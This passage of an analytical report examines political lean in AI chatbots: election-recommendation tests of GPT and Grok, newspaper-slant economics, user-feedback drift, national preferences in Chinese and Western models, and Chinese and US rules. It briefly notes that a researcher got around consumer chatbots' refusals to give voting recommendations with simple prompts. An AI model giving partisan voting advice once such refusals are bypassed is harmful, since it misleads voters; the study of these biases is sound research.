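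Those percentages exclude refusals. The table uses counts that *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) took from Convovo's published data on 479 races, with the question about each race asked three times.

| Answer, with search on | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Anything else | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Counting every answer, GPT recommended the Democrat 75% of the time and Grok recommended the Republican 66% of the time. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so they weren't just naming the likely winner.

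The two models also used different sources. Grok used non-partisan sites such as Ballotpedia, but its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action for 23%, and X for 41%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content deals with the last three, so commercial contracts may influence which sources its models use. GPT tended to search for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok tended to search for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes looked up only the Democratic candidate.

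At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with search turned off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and refused five times, so its preference hardly depended on search. Grok refused in 27 races and chose the Democrat in the other three. A later run covered all 479 races, three times each. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice was already "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's depended on "the search pattern".

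The conclusion about Grok is less secure than the one about GPT. As 林 points out, the second test both turned off search and supplied the names. Names should make it easier to choose, so the missing search is the more likely reason for the refusals, unless the party labels led Grok to refuse. But a refusal doesn't show which candidate a model would prefer. The pages may have given Grok a Republican preference, or they may only have led it to state one it already had. Parikh also suspects that both models were searching for reasons to justify an existing lean, which better fits the idea that Grok already had the preference. The three Democratic choices suggest instead that the pages created it, but three answers are very few.

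Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens of input that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see or remove. Parikh called these possible "hidden instructions", though they might be something ordinary, such as a description of the search tool. If the same text was present when search was off, it wasn't enough on its own to make Grok choose Republicans.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving each model the pages the other found. If Grok chose Democrats after reading GPT's pages, its lean would come mainly from what it reads. If it still chose Republicans, the pages would matter less than how Grok interprets them.

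Search can give a model a political lean that its owner does not seem to want. Before Japan's general election of February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI profiles of imaginary voters and collected 36,300 observations. The models overwhelmingly directed voters with left-leaning views to the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties also competed for those voters. Stanford APARC, a research centre on the Asia-Pacific, reports that the researchers attribute this to the information the models could access. They suggest that retrieval may shape voting advice as much as training does. Musk's company, xAI, presumably did not intend to favour the Communists, so search can push its models away from Musk's politics as well as towards them.

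### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI replied that Convovo had tested a developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that this isn't what people experience in ChatGPT. Both companies' consumer apps did refuse to answer the same question. Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts and received recommendations that largely matched the earlier ones.

A study of real accounts supports OpenAI on this point. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts about the election in the last days before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. When ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The answers changed in what they emphasised,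 with no substantial difference in sources or tone.

So Convovo's percentages are a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users read. They are more useful for finding causes, because a refusal in the app can hide the model's preference without removing it. Other companies also build products on the developer interface, and those products may lack the same safeguards.

### Musk's convictions and Grok's customers

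Musk's company, xAI, has moved Grok to the right. The strongest evidence is the Times's comparison of prompts, because Grok's answers shifted in line with Musk's complaints and the test came close to isolating the effect of the prompts. By 2026 Grok was also to the right of its rivals in the Swedish and role-play tests. But in the Post's test that June, two and a half years after launch, Grok 4.3 still argued only the left's side more often than only the right's. Either the training text or the methods that xAI shares with other developers seem to keep pulling it left, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

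The company's motive is harder to establish, but some changes seem to reflect Musk's convictions more than market research. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). A company that only wanted conservative customers would have had more obvious answers to choose from. Musk has also given more than $445 million to support Republican candidates in the 2026 midterms, according to a Bloomberg figure in Bot Mutiny's report.

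But xAI also presented Grok as an alternative to other chatbots, and The Decoder describes Grok's slant as tailored to the audience on X. At least one competitor treated Grok's politics as a selling point. The New Republic reports that Meta advertised Llama 4's political tilt as "comparable to Grok" when it released the model in April 2025. Even the answers that repeat Musk's personal views could help sell Grok if its customers admire him.

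With one company and one owner, conviction and commercial interest predict most of the same changes to Grok. They would predict different changes on subjects where Musk disagrees with the conservative users xAI might hope to attract. If Grok's answers matched Musk's views on those subjects even when such users complained, that would be evidence of conviction, whereas answers that matched the users' views would be evidence of a commercial motive.

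## Whether a political lean wins customers

Grok's history doesn't show whether its politics come from Musk's convictions or from a plan to attract customers. Researchers can also ask whether a political lean attracts customers at all. If a lean drives users away, the pursuit of profit is a poor explanation for it. Economists have studied the same question for newspapers, which also sell political information to people who disagree with one another.

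### Why rival newspapers move apart

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, built a model in which readers like news that fits their beliefs but dislike heavy distortion. A reader's benefit from buying a newspaper is

benefit = u − χ × s² − φ × (n − b)² − P

Here u is the basic value of reading the news, s is the slant, n is the news as printed, b is the reader's belief and P is the price. χ measures how much readers dislike slant, and φ how much they dislike being contradicted. Newspapers slant by leaving things out, as when one might report that unemployment has reached 6.3% without mentioning that it had already been 6.1%.

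If readers only want information (φ = 0), no newspaper slants its coverage. If readers all hold the same belief and dislike seeing it contradicted, two rival newspapers slant towards that belief exactly as much as a monopolist would, and competition only lowers the price. Chatbots could come to share a left lean in this way if the customers who mattered most to the companies were on the left.

The result changes when readers disagree with one another. A monopolist newspaper aims for the middle, unless opinions are so far apart that giving up some readers is more profitable. Two competing newspapers move apart until each is more extreme than its most extreme readers. If readers' beliefs run from −1 to 1, the newspapers settle at −1.5 and 1.5.

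They go that far because being far apart lets them charge more. With χ and φ both set to 1, each paper gets half the readers and charges 3 in the model's units. If the left-wing paper moved in to −1, its share would rise to 54%. But the papers would then be closer substitutes, and competition would push its price down to 2.71, so it would earn about 2% less. A single company that owned both papers would have no reason to go beyond the most extreme readers.

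The result depends on price competition, and on readers' annoyance at being contradicted growing at an increasing rate as the news moves further from their beliefs. Chatbot companies compete on price for subscribers and business customers. But many people use chatbots for free, and a company can't charge them more by differing from its rivals.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, proposed a different reason for slant. Customers who can't check a report judge its quality partly by whether it fits what they already believe, so a firm may slant its reports to look reliable. In this model, competition between independent outlets and outside evidence about who was right can both reduce bias. Chatbot users can often find out whether code runs or a recipe works, but they will never get such feedback on whether to abolish the death penalty, so this motive for slant would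 remain on questions like that.

### Readers' politics and owners' politics

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) studied 429 American dailies in *What Drives Media Slant?* to find out whose politics newspapers follow. They scored each paper by how closely the language of its news coverage resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress in 2005. They then compared the scores with local voting, the slant of other papers under the same owner, and political donations by the owners and their executives.

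Readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in slant among newspapers in the same state. Ownership explained 4%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both figures would be higher with a better measure of slant, because about 63% of the variation in the scores was measurement error. Newspapers with the same owner had similar slants, but mostly because owners tend to buy papers in similar places. Executives' donations had no clear relationship with slant.

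Right-leaning papers sold relatively better in Republican neighbourhoods, even within one metropolitan area. The researchers estimated that a typical paper would lose about 18% of its variable profit if it moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant, though the estimate is imprecise. The average paper was already close to its most profitable slant, which is evidence against the idea that journalists' politics were pulling the press as a whole to one side.

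They also compared the 18% with the cost of replacing the newsroom. Reporters and editors cost roughly 10% of variable profit, so a newspaper could pay up to 180% more for staff willing to write what readers wanted before the change lost money. This argument is weaker for AI companies, which compete hard for a small number of researchers and can't replace them as easily.

The findings give reason to doubt that an owner's politics usually outweigh customers' tastes, but they apply only partly to chatbots. Each newspaper had its own local market, where the study treated it as a monopolist. A newspaper in a conservative town can become more conservative without losing readers in a liberal one. A chatbot company sells much the same model everywhere, so it can't follow local opinion unless the model adapts to each user.

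### A new chatbot among three left-leaning ones

Suppose users' political views are spread evenly from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. Three chatbots sit at −0.4, and all chatbots are equally good and cost the same, so each user picks the nearest one. A fourth chatbot at −0.4 would get 25% of users. At +0.4, it would get everyone to the right of 0, which is 50%. Just to the right of −0.4, it would get nearly everyone to the right of the other three, or almost 70%.

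A company that cared only about its immediate market share would therefore move only slightly to the right. Each further 0.1 in that direction lowers its share by 2.5 percentage points, because it loses users in the middle and gains none on the far right, where users had already chosen it.

Rivals' reactions give the newcomer one reason to go further. If it stops at −0.39, an incumbent can move to −0.38 and leave the newcomer with about 0.5% of users. If it goes to +0.4, it keeps 20% even if an incumbent jumps just beyond it. If all four companies could move freely, one stable arrangement would have two of them at −0.5 and two at +0.5, with 25% each. The actual market has nothing like two major right-leaning chatbots, so either companies can't move their models that easily or politics matters much less to users than the example assumes.

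Capability can easily outweigh politics. Suppose users treat a weaker model as if it were politically further away. If the newcomer is at +0.4 and users count its weakness as 0.4, its share falls from 50% to 40%. If users cared twice as much about capability, the same weakness would count as 0.8. Any greater weakness would lose the newcomer all its users, because nobody is more than 0.8 closer to it than to its rivals. If the newcomer were at −0.39 instead, a weakness of just over 0.01 would lose it every user. A company with a slightly worse model therefore has more reason to position it far from its rivals than a company with an equal model does.

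### How much politics affects the choice

The figure of almost 70% also depends on users noticing a tiny political difference and always acting on it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic rule. The chance that a user picks a chatbot is proportional to exp(−α × distance), where distance is the political distance between them and α is the weight the user gives politics compared with everything else. Politics has no effect when α is 0, but when α is 2, being 0.1 closer to the user raises a chatbot's odds of being picked by about 22%.

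The values of α come from a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose which system to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one, even though the later task paid participants for accuracy.

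To convert these gaps into α, we need to know how different the systems seemed to users, which the experiment didn't measure. If one system was 0.2 closer to a user on the scale, the two gaps imply α values of about 1 and 2, or about 2 and 4 if it was only 0.1 closer. The table uses these values for the newcomer facing three rivals at −0.4.

| Weight on politics (α) | Newcomer just right of −0.4 | Newcomer at 0 | Newcomer at +0.4 |
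|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 32% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 41% |
| Users always pick the nearest | almost 70% | 60% | 50% |

When users are less exact, the tiny step gains almost nothing, because four nearly identical chatbots split the market equally. A large step is now better than a small one even if rivals don't move. But the newcomer gets nearly all of the benefit by moving to the centre. If its rivals lean left, a neutral chatbot already differs from them, and moving further, to +0.4, adds at most two points.

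The example leaves out that users aren't spread evenly and that a right-leaning chatbot might have more loyal subscribers than a neutral one. In the companion experiment, 71% of participants went back to a system they had chosen before. Törnberg and colleagues' figures imply a rate of about 65% when the systems had neutral labels and 77% when participants saw the brand names. Some of this loyalty may not be political, since people also return to a product because they think it is better.

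### What people pick and what they say they like

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information…*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) offered 293 Americans a choice between two fact-checking chatbots. Both ran on GPT-5.1, but one searched left-leaning news sites and the other right-leaning ones, and each had a system prompt that gave it the same political outlook as its sources. Participants saw only a list of example outlets for each chatbot, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

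About 36% of participants were conservative, so the right-leaning chatbot must have attracted between 30% and 39% of the full sample. That would be a large market for one company if several others shared the rest. But more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, and moderates chose much more like liberals than like conservatives. The reputation of the listed outlets may partly explain this.

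The same researchers ran another experiment in which 412 people had to use both chatbots. A correct verdict changed people's trust in a headline by similar amounts whichever side the chatbot was on, with small differences for true headlines. So people prefer a source from their own side when they can choose, but a source from the other side can still convince them.

Neither experiment offered a neutral chatbot, but Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested neutrality directly in their study of how Americans perceive chatbots' politics. The first round covered 24 models from eight companies and 30 political topics (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). More than 10,000 people compared the answers without knowing which model had written them, making 180,126 judgments (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*,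 2025).

On 18 of the 30 topics, people judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning. Republicans saw a left lean in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models. The perceived lean of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. On average, answers from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

The researchers then added an instruction to be neutral. People found the resulting answers less slanted and better, and on average said they were more likely to consider using the model. Republicans became modestly more interested. Free Systems reports that in the later round, from the summer of 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers that seemed unslanted much higher for quality. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted their own way higher than the other party did, but still below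 the neutral ones.

The quality ratings are weaker evidence than the instruction to be neutral, because someone who dislikes an answer for another reason may also call it slanted. The instruction avoids this problem by changing the answers themselves, but it also changed their tone. The neutral answers used more words such as "careful" and "complex", and people may have liked the thoughtful tone as much as the political balance. It is also much easier to say you would consider a product than to pay for it.

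These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies lean left because their customers want them to, since Democrats at least should then have preferred the slanted answers. Newspapers were, on average, close to their most profitable slant, but most chatbots in 2025 seem to have been further left than was most profitable. The companies could apparently have pleased users of both parties by moving towards the centre, so they seem more likely to have failed to remove the shared lean than to have chosen it to attract customers.

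People can prefer a political brand and still like neutral answers. In the study by He and colleagues, participants saw the sources before they chose, while Westwood and colleagues hid the models' names. A person who distrusts OpenAI may pick Grok because of what Musk says about it, and then prefer balanced answers. In that case, a company could win conservative customers through its marketing alone.

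### Conservative brands

Grok was nearly such a case in the summer of 2025, when people in the later round of the same study rated it the most left-leaning major model despite Musk's marketing. Preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which He and colleagues cite, suggests that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over the more neutral Perplexity for fact checks.

Truth Social's chatbot, Truth Search, is a clearer example of a chatbot whose answers don't match its brand's politics. It runs on Perplexity's technology, and Truth Social seems to have changed little except the sources. In Brookings' tests, Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, and the articles were often barely relevant. For a question about public broadcasting, it cited one article on the subject and two about education. Even so, its answers placed it left of centre on both scales of the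 Political Compass Test and among the "outsider left" in Pew's quiz.

Gab went further and changed its chatbot's answers. The chatbot, Arya, was the most conservative of the seven that Brookings tested. When asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot rated them equally or declined. But Arya was unreliable. It changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them, and it garbled answer options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly".

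The conservative answers also didn't extend to every kind of question. Arya mostly made left-leaning arguments in The Washington Post's 2026 test. A small company can fine-tune a model to choose conservative options in a quiz, but customers who use a chatbot mainly for work would notice the errors first. If they care about capability as much as customers in the worked example do, the political advantage would have to be very large to keep them. These tests measured the chatbots' answers, not their sales, so they don't show how many customers Gab or Truth Social lost because of errors.

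Sales figures for Grok would be hard to interpret because X has built Grok into its platform, where it replies to users who mention it. Many people may use it because it is convenient, so its popularity would be weak evidence that its politics attract them. A better test would be to follow Democratic and Republican users separately before and after a political change, such as the new prompts of July 2025, and compare them with users of other chatbots over the same weeks. If the change won customers, Republican use of Grok should have grown by more than Democratic use fell.

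### Selling to everyone

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a monopolist aims for the middle, and a company with customers on all sides of politics is in a similar position. The history of American newspapers fits this idea. In 1870 almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised a connection to a party, according to research by Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin that Free Systems describes. In the 20th century printing became cheaper, journalism became a profession, and papers increasingly competed on neutral facts.

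The trend later reversed as cable television, talk radio and the internet made room for outlets with narrower audiences. Social networks have since divided in the same way, with Bluesky on the left and X and Truth Social on the right. A product seems more likely to be partisan when it is cheap to launch, and more likely to be neutral when it needs a large audience. A frontier chatbot is very expensive to build and needs many customers, so in this respect it resembles a mass-market newspaper more than a talk show.

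Business customers strengthen the case for neutrality. A bank or retailer that puts a chatbot on its website serves voters of every party, and a political outburst from the chatbot would embarrass the company as well as the developer. xAI seems to have recognised this when it left the political instructions out of "Unprompted Grok", the version it sold to businesses. Governments can also be important customers, and some set their own political conditions.

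A small loss of business revenue could cancel what a company gains from a political lean. In the table, with α at 2, a newcomer that moves from the centre to +0.4 attracts about 5% more consumers. If half of its revenue comes from businesses, losing about 5% of that half would cancel the gain. With α at 1, the move brings no gain. Only a company with few business customers, or one whose conservative users pay considerably more than others, would profit from the move.

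A company can also serve both sides with one model that adapts to each user. Törnberg and Schimmel found that existing chatbots do this to some extent when told a user's party. Törnberg and colleagues trained three models on an even mix of Democratic and Republican preferences, with each preference labelled by the user's party. One of them, Mistral 7B, gave the two parties different answers on 19% to 24% of new questions, while a small Qwen model did so on only 3% to 4%. An adaptive chatbot could please partisans without losing the other half of the market, although people who compared their answers might trust it less.

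### Customers who change the model

Market forces could also shift a model's political lean without any decision by its developer. If Republicans choose Grok, Democrats choose Claude, and each company trains its model on its own users' ratings, the two models will drift apart and attract still more one-sided audiences. Törnberg and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

To test the training step, they trained two copies of the same model with DPO, using simulated users who ranked the model's answers according to survey data. 90% of the users were Democrats for one copy, and 90% were Republicans for the other. After training, the two copies gave different answers to 41% of 160 new questions for the small Qwen model, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral 7B. In all five runs with each model, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave the more Democratic answers on average.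 Some of the disagreement may be random variation in training, so the consistent direction is better evidence than the percentages.

The effect depended on keeping the two audiences apart. In another experiment with an even smaller Qwen model, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. A company that wanted to stop the drift could therefore balance the ratings by party before training, if it knew or could estimate its users' politics.

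The researchers then simulated 5,000 users and four chatbots over 100 rounds, with users' choices and the chatbots' training affecting each other. Small initial differences grew if users cared enough about politics and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. Otherwise, they faded. The main simulation set α at 4, near the top of the range from the companion experiment, so it shows the spiral under favourable conditions. The chatbots also start near the centre, with equal numbers of users on each side, so the simulation can explain how a gap between Grok and Claude might widen, but not why most chatbots began on the left.

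Real audiences probably split much more evenly than 90 to 10, and companies rarely disclose how they use customers' ratings. xAI and Anthropic could check whether the spiral has begun by comparing the politics of the users who rate their models' answers. If the two groups have similar politics, user feedback can't explain why the models lean differently.

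## Models from different countries and the rules of their markets

American chatbot companies hire from the same labour market, train on much of the same English text and obey the same national laws, so comparing them shows little about how these conditions affect a model's politics. Companies in China, France or the Gulf differ from them in all three ways at once. Models from different countries do answer political questions differently, as we would expect if developers or markets shape a model's politics. But many of the differences concern countries and their rulers, and it is hard to tell which condition produces them.

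### How models describe political figures

For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. They used these ratings instead of asking the models for their opinions. They did this in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). The figures below are from the January 2025 preprint. According to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), the journal npj Artificial Intelligence later published the study.

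To connect these ratings to politics, the researchers gave each person tags adapted from a coding scheme for party manifestos. The 61 tags included support for the European Union and opposition to it. The sets of answers differed most along a scale running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation.

Western models were more favourable than others to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models were especially critical of China's opponents. The two models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, and were less favourable to people associated with human rights and equality. These results are all relative, because the researchers subtracted the average for each tag and each region. A region's models can therefore appear to favour a group just by being less negative about it than models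 from other regions.

The contrast was sharpest between American models prompted in English and Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The people whom the American models described more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those whom the Chinese models described more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But the developer and the language both differ in this comparison, so it can't show how much each contributed.

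Buyl and colleagues also compared American models prompted in English. Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures, and an early version of Grok was at the other end. Meta's models were close to Gemini, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were close to Grok, which is a reason to doubt that Elon Musk's influence explains Grok's position. Nothing known about the politics of these companies' staff or owners would predict this grouping. It also fits poorly with The Washington Post's 2026 test, in which ChatGPT leaned left and Gemini gave both sides, but the models in the two tests were about two years apart, and describing a historical figure is a different task from arguing about a policy.

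Among Chinese models prompted in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model was more favourable to people associated with central planning. Qwen was also closer to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's model was closer to China and Russia. The researchers suggest that Baidu built its model for Chinese customers while Alibaba was competing internationally. National law and prompt language were the same for both companies, so they can't easily explain the difference, but many other things could, since the comparison covers only two companies.

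Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a model that tends to rate neutral prose as positive would get higher scores. The researchers did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they train their models.

### Whose side a model takes in a dispute

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) investigated when a national preference appears during training. They tested the base and chat versions of seven open models, each made by a different company and having 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four of the companies are Chinese, two are American and one, Mistral, is French.

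The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about conflicts between two unnamed countries. In one, the first country's military aircraft enters the second's airspace and is shot down. The first country blames a navigation error, and the second insists that the incursion was deliberate. The researchers filled in the names from a list of eight countries, which gives 28 pairs. They made the model choose which country had acted more justifiably, and also asked which had acted less justifiably.

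Each country appeared as both aggressor and defender, and as both first and second option. A model that favours China should pick it for one question and avoid it for the other. The main analysis used only the 31 scenarios in which answers reversed like this in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. Lowering the threshold to 50% kept 75 scenarios and didn't change the direction of the results.

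The table shows the log-odds of siding with China when the prompt was in English. Zero is neutral, and positive numbers mean a lean towards China. The base scores and changes for Llama and Gemma are ranges worked out from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Developer | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba, China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu, China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
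| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan, China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI, China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta, US | −0.2 to −0.3 | −0.96 | −0.7 to −0.8 |
| Gemma 4 8B | Google, US | −0.2 to −0.3 | −1.01 | −0.7 to −0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral, France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

Qwen's base model scored the equivalent of choosing China 46% of the time, and its chat model the equivalent of 95%. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model towards China if its maker was Chinese and away from China if its maker was Western.

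Yi was the exception, but its average combines opposite tendencies. It favored China over the United States (+1.43) and slightly over Japan (+0.28), but it favored the other five countries over China, most strongly Canada (−1.80).

Qwen favoured China against every other country. Its preference was over 4 against Japan, the United States and France, but only 1.11 against Venezuela and 0.78 against Indonesia. The preference also held across topics, from +0.54 in disputes over technology exports to +4.95 in disputes over sovereignty. Among invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, while Mistral rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral. These preferences therefore don't depend only on what the models have learned about real countries. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its preference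 by 56% on one question and 36% on the other.

### How much the seven families can prove

If the direction of each shift were random, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence, with a p-value of 0.032.

However, two of the base models are doubtful. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so its score is a ratio between two tiny numbers. GLM's supposed base model behaved so differently from the others that it may already have had some instruction training. Four of the other five families moved towards their maker's side, but repeating the second test on these five alone gives a p-value of about 0.17, and five is too small a sample to settle the question.

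The result for Qwen is much better supported than the general pattern. Its base model put 99.8% of its probability on the two answer options, so it could clearly follow the test's format. This weakens the objection that post-training only revealed an existing preference, though Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their test might miss a preference hidden in a base model.

Qwen's preference for China was much weaker when the researchers asked the chat models to explain their reasoning in one or two sentences before picking a country. On a scale from −1 (always against China) to 1 (always for China), Qwen's choices averaged only 0.03. It tended to pick whichever country was option B and write a justification to match. Its probabilities at the moment of choosing still favoured China, by 0.84 in log-odds, but this hardly affected which country it named. Mistral and Gemma still mostly chose against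 China, averaging −0.50 and −0.42.

The scenarios also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, probably the subjects on which a Chinese company has most reason to control its model's answers. Larger models may behave differently.

The paper's title overstates its evidence. The experiment shows that a measurable preference appeared after pretraining, but it can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and safety training. It also doesn't show that people's opinions caused the preference, since post-training data often comes from other models. Even if staff decisions caused it, the preference could have been a side effect of training for something else.

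### A national preference is not a left-right lean

A model that sides with China in an airspace dispute could have any position on abortion or taxes. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) also treats a preference between democracy and authoritarianism as a separate dimension of political bias.

Aldahoul and colleagues found that the same post-training moved Qwen 2.5 7B both towards China in international disputes and towards American Democrats on domestic policy.

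A single cause is unlikely to explain why Qwen came to favour both China and a Democrat's views on American healthcare. Chinese law and Chinese customers would give Alibaba little reason to teach its model those healthcare views. Qwen could have picked them up by copying answers from American models, but that wouldn't explain its shift towards China. Different examples in the same training set might have caused the two shifts.

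The main scale in the study of political figures doesn't correspond closely to left and right either. It contrasts pluralism with nationalism, and a Soviet leader could be on the left economically and still score as a nationalist. So a Chinese model's favourable assessments of Soviet leaders aren't evidence that it would support a larger welfare state.

### The language of the prompt

Switching languages doesn't change a model's weights, so any change in its answers must come from how it responds to the new language. Buyl and colleagues found that prompts in Chinese produced descriptions more favourable to China's supporters and more hostile to its critics. Russian prompts made descriptions more critical of the West. English, French and Spanish prompts gave similar results, with English the most central of the three. Tijl De Bie, who worked on the study, told Dolan that the language "matters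 quite a bit".

Pretraining text could explain this, as it did in Waight and colleagues' experiment with state-scripted articles. Post-training could also affect each language differently, for instance if a company wrote its examples about Chinese politics only in Chinese.

In Bladon and Bent's comparison of base and chat models, prompts in Chinese moved five of the seven chat models towards China, which could easily be chance. But their figures show that all seven base models also moved towards China, by 0.32 in log-odds on average. A shift in all seven is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016), and a shift in a base model points to pretraining. The chat models' shifts were not significantly larger than those of their base models. The paper attributes national preferences to post-training, but its data suggest that pretraining also contributes a small effect that depends on the prompt's language.

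The style of the translations is another possible explanation. Claude translated the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency. A model that has learned how Xinhua articles usually continue might favour China because of the style, whatever the language. Translating the scenarios in the style of an independent Chinese-language newspaper would test this.

Contrary to the expected pattern, Qwen's preference for China was strongest in English. It was 0.99 lower in Chinese and 2.02 lower in French. Bladon and Bent suggest that the preference was already so strong in English that Chinese couldn't increase it, but that doesn't explain why it fell.

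Mistral's preference for France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French, equivalent to choosing France 61% of the time instead of 19%. The researchers present this as an example of a developer's own language activating a preference for its country, but there are reasons to doubt that. The English score is unreliable because Mistral's chat model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers in English, compared with 60% in French. Five other chat models also had positive scores for France in French, including +0.57 for Google's Gemma, according to a table in the paper, although the paper's text describes Mistral's score as the only positive one.

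Mistral also moved towards China, by 1.13 when the prompts were in French and by 2.64 when they were in Chinese. Its strongest preferences appeared in English and mostly shrank in the other languages. This looks more like an odd response to the English version of the test than a preference for France that depends on prompts in French.

### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

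A technical standard from February 2024 sets pass marks for that assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. Another 500 or more questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and the model must refuse no more than 5% of those it is tested on. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025. Companies can run these tests themselves, but the Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were also questioning models from Alibaba, 01.AI and others in a mandatory review.

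The limit on refusals gives companies a reason to do more than block sensitive subjects. A chatbot that declined every question about Chinese politics would fail, so its developer has to make it answer some of them acceptably. The developer could do this at any stage from pretraining to the system prompt. The standard covers some of these stages. For example, companies must sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

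A company can also put a filter between the model and the user, which blocks or replaces answers without changing the model. Researchers who download an open model would then miss part of the law's effect. Bladon and Bent downloaded all seven model families they tested, so the small or negative scores for Yi, GLM and Baichuan don't show how those companies' public chatbots answered.

These rules prohibit discrimination by ethnicity, religion and sex, among other things, but they don't require a left-wing or right-wing position on Western policy debates. Training a Chinese model to avoid discriminatory content, as American developers also do with their models, might make it look more liberal on some American survey questions, though nobody seems to have tested this.

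### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States has no comparable approval process for chatbots, but the federal government has set political conditions for the models it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It sets out two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). DEI is the only dogma the order names, so companies have more reason to worry about complaints of a left lean than of a right one.

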